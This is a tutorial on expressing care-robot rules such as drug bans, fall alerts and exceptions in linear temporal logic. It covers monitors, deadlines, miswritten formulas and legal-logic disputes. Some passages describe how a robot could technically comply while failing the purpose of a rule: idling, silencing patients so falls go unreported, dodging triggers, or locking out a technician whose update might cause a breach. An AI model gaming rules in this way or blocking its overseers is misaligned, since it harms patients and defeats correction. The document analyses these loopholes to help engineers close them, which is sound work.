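The ban on unprescribed drugs, G ¬e, is one of the simplest formulas that can state an ethical rule. A trace satisfies it exactly when e is false at every step j ≥ 0.

### The automaton for G ¬e

A computer can check the formula with an automaton, a machine that reads a trace one step at a time and remembers only which state it is in. The automaton for G ¬e has two states:

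| Current state | If e is false at this step | If e is true at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | stay in Clear | move to Breached |
| Breached | stay in Breached | stay in Breached |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses automata of this kind to restrain learning agents. Some states are safe, and a trace satisfies the rule if the automaton visits only these. Here the only safe state is Clear. Suppose a patient falls at step 1 and the robot gives an unprescribed drug at step 2. The automaton is in Clear after steps 0 and 1, moves to Breached at step 2 and stays there.

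A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula while the robot is working. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that return "true", "false" or "?". Such a monitor returns "false" only when no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula. For G ¬e, this happens at the step when the robot gives the drug, because nothing the robot does later can change what was true at that step.

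Until then the verdict is "?", since the robot might still give such a drug. On an endless trace the monitor never outputs "true", however long the robot behaves well. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that a monitor for a formula of the form G p has no state for that verdict. A positive verdict requires either that the trace end, as in LTLf, or that something be known about the robot. In one of Bollig's examples, a certain event guarantees that no error will follow, so the monitor can output "true" when that event occurs. Permanently sealing the robot's drug drawer would have the same effect.

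Reporting a breach when it happens comes too late to prevent it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

### Safety properties

G ¬e is a safety property. By the standard definition, from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), a requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls such a beginning a bad prefix, a term it takes from Kupferman and Vardi. For G ¬e, the steps up to and including the first e form a bad prefix.

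"Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to harm. A ban on opening the curtains is a safety property, while a rule that the robot must eventually alert a nurse after a fall is not, even though the second rule matters much more to patients.

F p fails the definition. After any finite prefix of a trace, p can still come true, so a trace that violates F p has no bad prefix.

The operators in a formula don't determine whether it is a safety property. ¬F e is a safety property even though it contains F, because it is equivalent to G ¬e. G F b contains G but is not a safety property, because the alerts could still recur forever after any finite beginning. Bollig also classifies X p as a safety property. It requires something to happen, but at the next step, so a breach is visible at that step.

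### When the ban applies

A hospital may want to ban unprescribed drugs only at certain times. Suppose the ward has one patient, and let c now mean "the patient consents" and z mean "the patient is asleep".

| Scope | Formula | Rule for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Never | G ¬e | The robot never gives an unprescribed drug. |
| Not before c | ¬e W c | The robot gives no unprescribed drug until the patient has consented. |
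| Never again after a | G(a → G ¬e) | Once the patient has fallen, the robot never again gives an unprescribed drug. |
| Only while z is false | G(z → ¬e) | The robot gives unprescribed drugs only while the patient is awake. |

Four short traces show how these rules differ. Each pair of braces lists the propositions true at one step, and no proposition is true after the steps shown.

| Trace | G ¬e | ¬e W c | G(a → G ¬e) | G(z → ¬e) |
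|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c}, {e} | false | true | true | true |
| {e}, {a} | false | false | true | true |
| {c}, {a}, {e} | false | true | false | true |
| {c}, {z, e} | false | true | true | false |

The consent rule, ¬e W c, is permanently satisfied once the patient has consented, so the robot may go on giving unprescribed drugs after the patient withdraws consent. If c is true at every step while consent is in force, the hospital can instead write G(¬c → ¬e), which bans unprescribed drugs at every step without consent.

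The rule about falls may be too strict because it never lapses. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online collection of formula templates from Specification Patterns, includes a version in which the ban ends. If m means "a doctor examines the patient", the rule becomes G((a ∧ ¬m) → (¬e W m)), which bans unprescribed drugs from the time of a fall until the next examination.

Replacing W with U would make the consent rule wrong, as it did the rule against false alarms. Alpern and Schneider observe that "until" combines a safety property with a requirement that something eventually happen. In ¬e U c, these two parts are ¬e W c and F c, so a robot trying to satisfy the formula would have a reason to press the patient for consent. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) uses U in its "avoid until" template, which makes sense when the second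 event is part of a robot's mission. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) uses the weak operator in its communication patterns because the strong one would require a robot that has lost its signal to succeed in reconnecting.

The Specification Patterns template for "e is absent before c", F c → (¬e U c), is also wrong for consent because it is true whenever c never happens. It would allow the robot to drug a patient who never consents. If the robot gives the drug first and the patient consents later, a monitor reports the breach only when the patient consents. A 2019 bug report from the research institute fortiss, *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns*, lists as an error a tool's output of F e → (¬e U c) instead of this template. That formula is equivalent to ¬e W c, which is correct for a consent rule.

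### Formulas that forbid too little

For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested students and researchers on LTL over two years. Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas, as an engineer must do to write rules. The project began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

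Each formula below looks plausible but accepts a trace that the intended rule forbids.

| Intended rule | Miswritten as | What the formula requires | A trace it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never e | ¬e | No e at step 0 | { }, {e} |
| Never e | ¬G e | At least one step without e | {e}, {e}, {e}, then nothing |
| Never e | ¬F G e | e never becomes permanent | {e}, { }, {e}, { }, repeating forever |
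| Never e again after a | G(a → ¬e) | No e at the step of a fall | {a}, {e} |
| Never e again after a | a → G ¬e | No e at all, if there is a fall at step 0 | { }, {a}, {e} |
| No e before c | F(c ∧ F e) | At some point c, and e then or later | {e}, {c}, {e} |

In the second and third rows, the negation is in the wrong place. "Never" means "always not", so a prohibition on e is written G ¬e or, equivalently, ¬F e. The formula ¬G e means only "not always e". Over finite traces, ¬F G e is also too weak, since it requires only that e be false at the last step of the shift.

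The last row adapts an example from *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), in which an expert wants a robot to visit the kitchen before the office but writes a formula that still lets it enter the office first. In the consent example, the formula also requires the robot to give an unprescribed drug at some point.

To prevent such errors, Menghi and colleagues collected 22 templates for robot missions, which could produce 1,154 of the 1,251 existing specifications they examined. An engineer still has to pick the right template. Testing it on a few short traces, including one in which nothing happens, is a quick way to find a wrong choice.

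### Obeying by doing nothing

Because e is an action of the robot, a robot that does nothing satisfies G ¬e. It also satisfies every other ban on its own actions, so such bans cannot conflict as long as doing nothing is always possible and never counts as a banned action.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, contains a few "hard constraints", such as never assisting in a bioweapons attack. These restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent such attacks by others, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. Anthropic accepts the unattractive consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. It also acknowledges that refusing too often has serious downsides.

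Whether a robot can comply with G ¬e by doing nothing depends on how the engineer defines e. Suppose the robot operates an infusion pump and the prescription expires while the pump is running. If e includes continuing an infusion, the robot violates G ¬e by doing nothing.

A robot that does nothing obeys a ban on giving unprescribed drugs, but it also withholds the prescribed ones. A ban therefore needs a task or an obligation alongside it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, combine these in simulated agents that gather apples near a river. The agents normally seek reward while taking prohibitions into account. When something triggers an obligation, such as a duty to clean the polluted river, they switch to planning how to fulfil it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that the distinction between prohibitions and obligations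 is not fundamental, but the two still differ in practice if an idle agent obeys the prohibition while violating the obligation.

### One breach or a hundred

The formula G ¬e is false whether the robot gives one unprescribed drug or a hundred, so after the first breach, a robot whose only aim is to make the formula true has no reason to avoid another.

The same problem can arise before any breach. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider agents that maximise their probability of satisfying all their norms. If such an agent cannot avoid breaking some norm, that probability is zero for every policy, so the method cannot distinguish a policy with one breach from a policy with many. They therefore added the per-step penalties described earlier. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan likewise attach a penalty to every step that violates a prohibition. Both methods count breaches through these penalties because the formula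 doesn't count them.

LTL can count up to a fixed limit. "At most one unprescribed drug" is G(e → ¬X F e), meaning that after any e there is no later one. "At most two" needs another layer:

G(e → ¬X F(e ∧ X F e))

Each higher limit needs a longer formula, which still gives only a yes or a no. The Specification Patterns formula for "at most 2" counts each unbroken stretch as one occurrence, so drugs given at three consecutive steps would count only once. A hospital that wants the number of breaches should count the steps at which e is true, or have the monitor return to Clear after each report.

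### Side constraints

Some philosophers hold that moral prohibitions limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal and are not themselves goals. Robert Nozick called these limits side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a case in which A can stop W from killing three people only by killing B. If the aim were to minimise killings, A should kill B. On Nozick's view A may not, because the constraint applies to A's own conduct. The constraint also does not require A to save the three.

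G ¬e resembles a side constraint in that only the robot's own actions can breach it. If a second robot is about to give three unprescribed drugs, the first may not give one to stop the second, and G ¬e does not require the first to intervene in any other way. G ¬e is less like a side constraint when breaches are repeated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who kills three people violates the constraint three times, whereas G ¬e is false whether the robot breaches it once or three times.

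Suppose a fault will make the robot give five unprescribed drugs tonight unless it gives one now. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, notes that a side constraint forbids an act even when the agent's purpose is to minimise its own acts of that type, so the robot may not give the drug now. G ¬e (the robot never gives an unprescribed drug) is false either way, so it does not rank the two options. Penalising each breach does rank them, but if the penalties are equal, it ranks giving the drug now higher, which is the trade-off that a side constraint excludes.

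A prohibition's effect also depends on how the software uses the formula. Portmore contrasts side constraints with a teleological approach, which gives the agent the end of not performing certain acts and weighs it against other ends. The ban is a side constraint if the software removes forbidden actions from the robot's options at each step. If the software instead plans to keep G ¬e true over the whole trace, compliance becomes an end, even if no other end can outweigh it. A robot that plans this way might lock out a technician whose update could lead it to breach the ban later.

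Nozick also allows the people his constraints protect to waive their rights. Someone who agrees to a boxing match, for example, waives the right not to be punched. G ¬e doesn't allow for waivers, though the consent rules do. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when breaking one would avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", but G ¬e forbids the drug even in a catastrophe, unless the hospital writes in an exception.

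## Writing a conditional obligation

The hospital's rule about falls might read "if a patient falls, the robot must ensure that a nurse gets an alert". It doesn't specify how soon the alert is due or whether the robot has to send it itself. Several formulas fit the rule, and a robot can satisfy one of them while violating another.

### How soon the alert is due

On the afternoon described earlier, a patient fell at step 1 and the robot alerted a nurse at step 3. The table compares that trace with two variants in which the robot alerts a nurse sooner after the same fall.

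| Formula | When the alert is due | Alert at step 3 (the afternoon) | Alert at step 1 | Alert at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(a → b) | At the step of the fall | false | true | false |
| G(a → X b) | At the next step | false | false | true |
| G(a → (b ∨ X b)) | At the step of the fall or the next | false | true | true |
| G(a → F b) | At the step of the fall or any later step | true | true | true |

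The formula G(a → X b) is false when the robot alerts a nurse only at the step of the fall, because X refers to the next step. An engineer who means "by the next step" should Replace X b with b ∨ X b. A limit of two steps is b ∨ X b ∨ X X b, which the afternoon's trace satisfies. In this form, a limit of k steps contains k(k + 1)/2 copies of X. If a step lasts one second and the hospital allows two minutes, that makes 7,260 copies. The equivalent nested form b ∨ X(b ∨ X(b ∨ …)) uses only 120.

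The engineer also has to decide what must happen within the limit. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe a planning agent that advises rescuers after an earthquake. The agent's deadlines are measured in time units from the end of the action that triggers the norm, and an obligation can require the agent either to start an action by the deadline or to finish it by then. In their example, building a shelter takes four units, so an agent given three units could comply only if the obligation were to start building. On the ward, b could become true when the robot places a call or when a nurse answers it. A limit of a few seconds may leave time only for placing the call.

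A shift can end before the time limit does. If a patient falls at the last step, the robot can meet a two-step limit only by alerting a nurse at once. The engineer can excuse the robot in such cases by writing b ∨ ¬X ¬(b ∨ ¬X ¬b), which is true whenever the shift ends before the two steps are up. The hospital then needs another way to carry the duty into the next shift, or nobody will have to report the fall.

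### Postponing the alert for ever

G(a → F b) sets no limit on the delay between a and b. It is a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that satisfies the formula. Suppose a patient falls and a million steps pass without an alert. If the robot then alerts a nurse and nobody falls again, the whole trace still satisfies the formula.

If a robot ignores every fall on a ward where nobody else raises the alarm, the infinite trace violates the formula, since F(a ∧ G ¬b) is true. But an observer could not say at any step that the breach has happened. A monitor can't give a positive verdict either, because another patient might fall and get no help, so it outputs "?" forever.

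In *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, Broersen concludes that a duty to achieve something needs a deadline. His example is an obligation to stop smoking at some point in the future. The smoker can always claim that he will stop later, so he never violates it, and Broersen holds that an obligation must be possible to violate.

Broersen considers the objection that someone who has to return a library book some day, and burns it, seems to have violated an obligation without a deadline. He accepts that the objection has force, but replies that it doesn't cover smoking, since a smoker can hardly destroy the possibility of stopping. He also finds it contrived to interpret "return the book some day" as "do not destroy the book". In LTL alone, the burning isn't a breach, because in one possible continuation the borrower returns the burnt book. To exclude that continuation,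 the engineer has to add the fact that nobody can return a burnt book.

Broersen also separates the obligations an agent considers when it acts from the requirements a designer places on the agent. A requirement without a deadline makes sense for a designer, because a design can fail to meet it. Pnueli used such formulas as design requirements. G(a → F b) can therefore serve as a requirement on the robot's software, but it is a poor rule for a ward manager who has only the log.

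Alechina and colleagues use the same form for a duty to destroy personal information collected without authorisation. They say in a footnote that a real rule would set a time limit, such as the next state. A time limit turns the liveness property into a safety property. If the robot violates G(a → (b ∨ X b)), the violation is visible one step after the fall.

### Deadlines set by an event

A deadline can also be an event whose timing nobody knows in advance. Let d now mean "the doctor's round begins". Neufeld and colleagues give formulas for two kinds of obligation with such a deadline:

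- An achievement obligation requires b to happen at least once before d. Its compliance specification is G(a → (b R ¬d)).
- A maintenance obligation requires b to hold at every step until d. Its compliance specification is G(a → (d R b)).

Alerting a nurse before the round is an achievement obligation. As a maintenance obligation, it would require a new alert at every step. A better example of a maintenance obligation is staying with the patient until the round begins, written G(a → (d R g)), where g = "the robot is beside the patient". The earlier ban on unprescribed drugs between a fall and a doctor's examination was also a maintenance obligation. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) observe in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* that prohibitions make up a large class of maintenance obligations.

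The formula b R ¬d requires the alert (b) to come at an earlier step than the start of the round (d). If a patient falls at step 1 and the round begins at step 5, an alert at step 4 is in time, but an alert at step 5 is too late. If the patient falls at the step when the round begins, the robot breaks the rule whatever it does. Broersen's definition counts an act at the deadline step as on time, and ¬d W b has the same effect in LTL. With that formula, if the patient falls at step 5, the robot can still comply by alerting a nurse at step 5.

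The doctor's round might never take place. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, define an achievement obligation for business processes that requires the act even then. Applied to the ward, their definition amounts to ¬d U b. The table shows what each version requires from the step where a fall occurs onwards.

| After a fall | If d comes | If d never comes on an endless trace | If the shift ends before d |
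|---|---|---|---|
| b R ¬d | Alert at an earlier step than d | Nothing | Nothing |
| ¬d W b | Alert no later than d | Nothing | Nothing |
| ¬d U b | Alert no later than d | Alert eventually | Alert by the last step |
| d R g | Stay up to and including the step of d | Stay for ever | Stay up to and including the last step |

If the doctor cancels the round, a robot that follows b R ¬d never has to report the fall. The hospital probably wants ¬d U b instead. Even then, if a patient falls at the last step of a shift, the robot has only that step to send the alert.

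Colombo Tosatto and colleagues also count a maintenance obligation as satisfied only if the deadline occurs. By itself, this rule would put a robot in breach if it stayed with the patient all shift and no doctor came. They avoid the problem by assuming that the last step of every trace counts as a deadline. Their maintenance obligation then agrees with d R g.

Broersen shows that maintaining g until d is equivalent to achieving d before g stops. In LTL, substituting d for b and ¬g for d in the achievement formula b R ¬d gives d R g. For example, staying with the patient until the round begins means the round begins before the robot leaves. An agent can therefore comply with "b before d" either by doing b or by holding off d.

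Holding off d is harmless in Broersen's example of a driver who must indicate before turning, since a driver who never turns has done nothing wrong. It is a problem if the hospital requires the robot to alert a nurse before leaving the room, because the robot could comply by staying in the room and telling nobody. Broersen therefore reserves the term "deadline" for an event the agent cannot put off indefinitely. The simulated merchant from earlier had such a deadline because it had to reach the market before sundown. Neufeld and colleagues trained it with a penalty of 50 for being late, and it took a shorter and less profitable route.

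In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler required a Pac-Man player to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. The player influences this deadline, so it could comply by keeping its score below 100 forever. Their agents didn't do this. Without the norm, agents missed the deadline in 65% to 73% of games. The better of two training methods cut this to about 6%, and the agents still won 83% of their games with an average score of 1,441.

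Once the doctor's round has begun without an alert, G(a → (b R ¬d)) is false, and a late alert can't make it true. But the hospital still wants a nurse to know about the fall. Governatori and colleagues compare two commercial deadlines. A customer who misses the 30-day limit on an invoice still has to pay, but a wedding cake that arrives after the party is useless. In their logic, the duty to pay lasts until the customer pays, and missing the limit counts as a violation. An engineer can get a similar result by keeping G(a → (b R ¬d)) and G(a → F b) as separate rules, so that a late alert breaks only the first.

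### What "ensure" means

Suppose a patient falls and a visitor fetches a nurse while the robot stands idle. If "ensure" means only that b occurs, the robot has complied. The formula G(a → F b) has this meaning because b doesn't mention the robot.

If "ensure" means that the robot does b, the robot has failed. An engineer can express this reading in LTL by replacing b with the proposition "the robot has alerted a nurse". *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) instead uses an operator for "the agent sees to it that", so that an agent is in violation only if it was responsible for the act or omission. LTL has no such operator, so the proposition has to name the agent.

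"Ensure" can also mean that the robot has a way to bring about b whatever others do. Broersen formalizes this in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose operators express that a group of agents has a strategy that produces a result however everyone else acts. A strategy is a choice of action for each state.

No LTL formula over a and b can express whether the robot was able to call the nurse. If a visitor fetches her after a fall, the trace is the same whether or not the robot had a working radio to call her with. Engineers have to use a model of the ward to work out what the robot can do.

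The formula can also be false because of a failure the robot could not have avoided. If the radio is broken and no one else is around, a fall without an alert still makes G(a → (b R ¬d)) false once the round begins. Broersen defines a version of obligation that applies only if the agent can achieve the result before the deadline, reasoning that a realistic agent should not base decisions on duties it cannot meet. A compliance specification has no such condition, so a violation doesn't show that the robot was at fault.

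A hospital that writes "ensure" probably wants a nurse to hear about falls even when no visitor is there to help. The engineer can express this by requiring G(a → F b) to hold on every trace that the robot's policy could produce, including those where nobody else acts. The formula alone means only that an alert follows each fall.

### Several falls and one alert

If patients fall at steps 1 and 2 and the robot alerts a nurse once, at step 3, the trace satisfies G(a → F b) because the alert comes after both falls. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove a similar result for obligations with deadlines. If a second trigger occurs while an achievement obligation is still unfulfilled, one act after the second trigger fulfils both obligations. For a maintenance obligation, complying from the first trigger until the deadline also fulfils the obligation created by the second trigger.

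One alert may be enough if the nurse comes to the room and sees both patients. If the alert names only one of them, the other may stay on the floor while the formula is true. The engineer can prevent this with separate propositions for each patient:

G(a₁ → F b₁) ∧ G(a₂ → F b₂)

Two breaches can also be counted as one. Suppose the doctor's round begins and nobody has reported either fall. The automaton that Neufeld and colleagues use for achievement obligations tracks only whether an alert is outstanding, so it registers one breach and then returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, they return the automaton to its state just before the breach, since the duty is still in force. Each step the robot spends away from the patient then counts as a separate breach.

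Some duties require a separate act for each trigger. A tenant who owes rent for May and June has to pay twice, but a single payment after both bills satisfies "whenever rent is due, the tenant eventually pays". Mellema and Dignum handle this by comparing the number of payments with the number of deadlines that have passed, so a tenant who pays twice before the May deadline violates nothing in June. They acknowledge the odd consequence that the tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until he has paid for May or the May deadline has passed.

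LTL cannot require a separate alert for each fall if the number of unreported falls has no upper limit. The automaton for a formula has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. An engineer can write the requirement in LTL for a fixed maximum, such as one unreported fall per bed, or have a separate program number the falls and match each one with an alert.

### Miswritten conditionals

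Each formula below looks like a translation of "whenever a patient falls, a nurse eventually gets an alert" but gives the wrong verdict on a short trace. All atomic propositions are false after the steps shown.

| Miswritten as | What the formula requires | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| a → F b | An alert, if there is a fall at step 0 | Wrongly accepts { }, {a} |
| G a → F b | An alert, if there is a fall at every step | Wrongly accepts {a}, { } |
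| F a → F b | An alert at any time, if there is ever a fall | Wrongly accepts {b}, {a} |
| F(a → b) | At least one step that has an alert or no fall | Wrongly accepts {a}, { } |
| G(a ∧ F b) | A fall at every step, and alerts that never stop | Wrongly rejects {a}, {b} |

The formula F(a → b) excludes almost nothing, since a single step without a fall makes it true. G(a ∧ F b) is dangerous as an instruction, because a robot could satisfy it only if patients fell at every step. Both formulas pair a temporal operator with the wrong connective. A rule about every fall normally combines G with →, as in G(a → F b). A statement that some fall went unreported combines F with ∧, as in F(a ∧ G ¬b).

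### Complying by preventing the trigger

The robot can comply with a correctly written conditional by preventing falls, an option the hospital may not have considered, or by alerting a nurse at each fall. G(a → b) is equivalent to its contrapositive, G(¬b → ¬a), because both formulas fail exactly when some step has a fall and no alert. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the automaton for a conditional obligation accepts the trace at every step as long as the trigger stays false.

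The same applies when the alert may come later. The contrapositive of G(a → F b) is G(G ¬b → ¬a), which means that if no alert occurs at or after a given step, no patient falls at that step. If the robot's radio has permanently failed and nobody else will send an alert, the robot can comply only if no patient falls again.

The hospital would often want this. A robot that dries wet floors and brings patients their walking frames prevents falls, so it has fewer to report. A robot that ties patients to their beds also prevents falls. A robot that moves the call button out of reach, or persuades patients not to mention their falls, may not prevent any. If the hospital learns about falls only from patients, all three robots could produce the same log, in which a never appears.

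The definition of a determines whether the robot that silences patients has complied. If a means "a patient has fallen", the robot has broken the rule and the log is wrong. But an engineer might define a as "a patient has reported a fall", since the robot receives reports. A silenced patient then never triggers the duty, so the robot complies.

The earthquake planner has a similar loophole. Shams and colleagues forbid the agent to build a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5, and give it 18 points for organising a survivors' camp. The ban applies only after the agent detects shocks, and detecting them is one of its own actions. The agent could therefore skip the detection and earn the 18 points without risking the penalty, even though the ground is still shaking.

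A conditional obligation in deontic logic need not have this equivalence. Let p mean "the patient reports the fall", and suppose the hospital requires an alert after every reported fall. The compliance specification G((a ∧ p) → b) is equivalent to G((a ∧ ¬b) → ¬p), which rules out a report when there is a fall and no alert. But the hospital surely doesn't think that patients ought not to report a fall whenever the robot fails to call a nurse. Even without an alert, it may rank a reported fall above an unreported one, because someone might read the report later. On the account that ranks possible worlds, O(b|a ∧ p) can then be true while O(¬p|a ∧ ¬b) is false.

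Mellema and Dignum recognise that their use of → to link acts with violations brings in the familiar problems of this conditional, and suggest "counts as" rules as a possible alternative. An engineer who stays with LTL has to exclude the unwanted ways of complying one at a time. The label for a should come from something the robot can't influence, such as sensors in the floor. The hospital can also ban the robot from hindering reports and restraining patients. If the hospital relies on the robot to notice falls, it should require the robot to look into every room at least once an hour. That duty has no trigger, so the robot can't avoid it by preventing one.

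## Exceptions, permissions and duties that follow a breach

Under G ¬e, the care robot must withhold adrenaline from a patient in anaphylactic shock if nobody has prescribed it, even if a doctor authorises the dose by phone. The hospital could avoid this by counting the phone call as a prescription. Or it could keep the definition of e and write an exception into the formula, so that the log still shows emergency doses as unprescribed. Let c now mean "a doctor's emergency authorisation is in force".

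### Writing an exception into the condition

The hospital now has two rules: a ban on unprescribed drugs, and a strong permission to give them when c is true. Since a permission on its own excludes no traces, Neufeld and colleagues merge such a pair into one conditional obligation by putting the negation of the exception into the trigger. O(¬e|⊤) becomes O(¬e|¬c), with this compliance specification:

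G(¬c → ¬e)

This is equivalent to G(e → c), which requires an authorisation at every step where the robot gives an unprescribed drug. The robot may give the drug when c is true, but it doesn't have to.

The engineer has to merge the rules because adding a separate formula can't create an exception. The robot must satisfy every formula in its specification, so an extra formula can only rule out more traces. Whatever followed from the original formulas still follows, a property logicians call monotonicity. An exception has to allow some traces that the original rule excluded, here those on which c and e are true at the same step, and no added formula can do that while G ¬e stays in the specification.

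The engineer therefore has to know every exception when writing the ban, or rewrite the ban whenever a new one comes up. Suppose the hospital also exempts patients in a supervised drug trial (t), and later decides that an emergency authorisation doesn't cover patients with a recorded allergy (y). The formula then becomes G(e → ((c ∧ ¬y) ∨ t)).

Exceptions in real regulations can be much more complicated. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, studied the US rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, and another exempts donations of source plasma. A third requires banks to use a screening kit for the test, but only where the first rule requires a test, so anyone who merges the exemption into the first rule must also copy it into the third. The full testing rule has six exceptions with their own qualifications,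 and merging can produce an obligation exponentially larger than the original rules.

Dinesh and colleagues kept the rules separate and extended LTL so that one rule can refer to another. Their method marks the donations that the exemption covers and applies the testing rule to the rest. Checking is slower as a result, because resolving a reference can involve working out whether one LTL formula follows from others.

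Rules like these are defeasible, meaning that each one holds unless something defeats it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives an example from driving. A car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right there if that is safe. People see at once that the permission limits the ban, but software also needs a "counts as" rule to the effect that turning right is a way of proceeding. Neufeld writes such rules in defeasible deontic logic, where the hospital's two rules would be:

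- ⇒O ¬e
- c ⇝O e

The double arrow marks a rule that holds unless something defeats it. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can block a conclusion but can't establish one. With no facts, a theorem prover derives that the robot ought not to give the drug, but it no longer derives this once c is added as a fact. In LTL, adding a fact can't remove a conclusion. Adding another exception takes one more line and leaves the ban unchanged.

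Two recent systems also remove the need to list exceptions by hand. The method in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) adds exceptions automatically when people state norms that conflict. If an obligation and a prohibition overlap only in part, the prohibition applies in the overlap, regardless of which was stated first. If the robot had a duty to relieve severe pain, the ban on unprescribed drugs would therefore still apply, and the robot would have to relieve the pain by other means.

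*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* decides exceptions case by case. Its software contains models of the stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, and combines their arguments for and against applying a norm. If the result is still undecided after the stakeholders are ranked, the software doesn't apply the norm and records no violation. That default doesn't suit a hard ban, because the robot could give the drug without a recorded breach if the models of the doctor and the pharmacy produced conflicting arguments and the ranking didn't resolve the conflict.

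### Deriving the formula from prioritised rules

Neufeld and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic to produce an LTL formula. Their algorithm, introduced earlier, excludes any combination of propositions that breaks a rule. The rules may include strong permissions and priorities between conflicting rules. A theorem prover takes each combination in turn as its facts and works out what the rules require.

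With only c and e, there are four combinations: { }, {c}, {e} and {c, e}. The ban applies in { } and {e}, and only {e} breaks it. So the formula should exclude steps where e is true and c is false, which gives G ¬(e ∧ ¬c). This is equivalent to G(¬c → ¬e), so the algorithm produces the merged rule by itself.

The formula printed in the paper contains a slip that would undo this. For each bad combination, it lists only the true propositions, so {e} produces G ¬e, which also excludes {c, e} and removes the exception. The paper's proof that the output is a compliance specification assumes that any trace failing the formula contains a bad combination. A counterexample is a trace where c and e are true at the first step and nothing is true afterwards. Listing the false propositions as well fixes both the formula and the proof.

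The algorithm's running time is exponential because it calls the prover once for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n propositions. Each call takes time proportional to the size of the rules, but 20 propositions require 1,048,576 calls and 30 require more than a billion. A second version, which handles actions, also goes through every possible transition for each combination. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the algorithm needs to run only once, before training, but a hospital would have to run it again whenever its rules changed.

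The simulated merchant's rules against deforestation include a strong permission to pick up wood when carrying none, so the best compliant route brings exactly one piece to market. The stricter version adds a permission that depends on another: if the merchant may pick up wood, it may also cut it from a tree. The algorithm handled this too, apart from the problem with describing actions by states. The best-known objection to writing norms in LTL also arises from permissions that depend on other permissions.

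### The Privacy Act dispute

Governatori based the objection on an imaginary Privacy Act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information, except under a court order that authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information, except those with permission to collect personal information.

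The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the illegal collection of personal information, but it doesn't mean the organisation ever had permission to collect it. Section 3 therefore still forbade collecting the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

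Let A = "the organisation collects personal information", B = "it destroys that information unread", C = "a court order authorises the collection" and D = "it collects medical information". Governatori wrote prohibitions with G and permissions with F. His first version contradicted itself whenever there was a court order, because it required both G ¬A and F A. He removed the contradiction by putting ¬C into the condition of the ban, as in the hospital's exception. For the defence in section 2 he defined a new operator, ⊗, such that ¬A ⊗ B is equivalent to G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B). Either the organisation never collects personal information, or it does so and destroys it at that step or later. His final version has four formulas, which must all be true at every step:

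- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

The organisation's trace satisfies all four formulas, even though every lawyer Governatori asked considered it illegal. N1 is true because of the destruction, and N2 is true because there is never a court order. Governatori meant N3 to extend the ban on personal information to medical information, but its condition, G ¬A, is false until the organisation has finished collecting. After that, the organisation collects no more medical information, so N3 is true throughout. N4 is true because the organisation collected both kinds of information at once.

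Alechina and colleagues replied that these formulas are at fault, and that LTL itself is not. They sorted all traces into three classes, with one formula for each:

- Compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Compensated, which they call weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every trace is either compliant, compensated or violating. The formula for compliant traces is equivalent to G(¬C → (¬A ∧ ¬D)), which has the same form as the hospital's exception. A trace is compliant if the organisation never collects personal or medical information without a court order. It is compensated if the organisation collects personal information without a court order at least once, but eventually destroys all such information and never collects medical information without a court order. All other traces are violating.

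The table compares both sets of formulas on short traces in which no atomic proposition is true after the steps shown. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues give the same result as the Act in every row.

| Trace | Status under the Act | N1 to N4 |
|---|---|---|
| { } | compliant | all true |
| {A}, {B} | compensated | N4 false |
| {A, D}, {B} | violating | all true |
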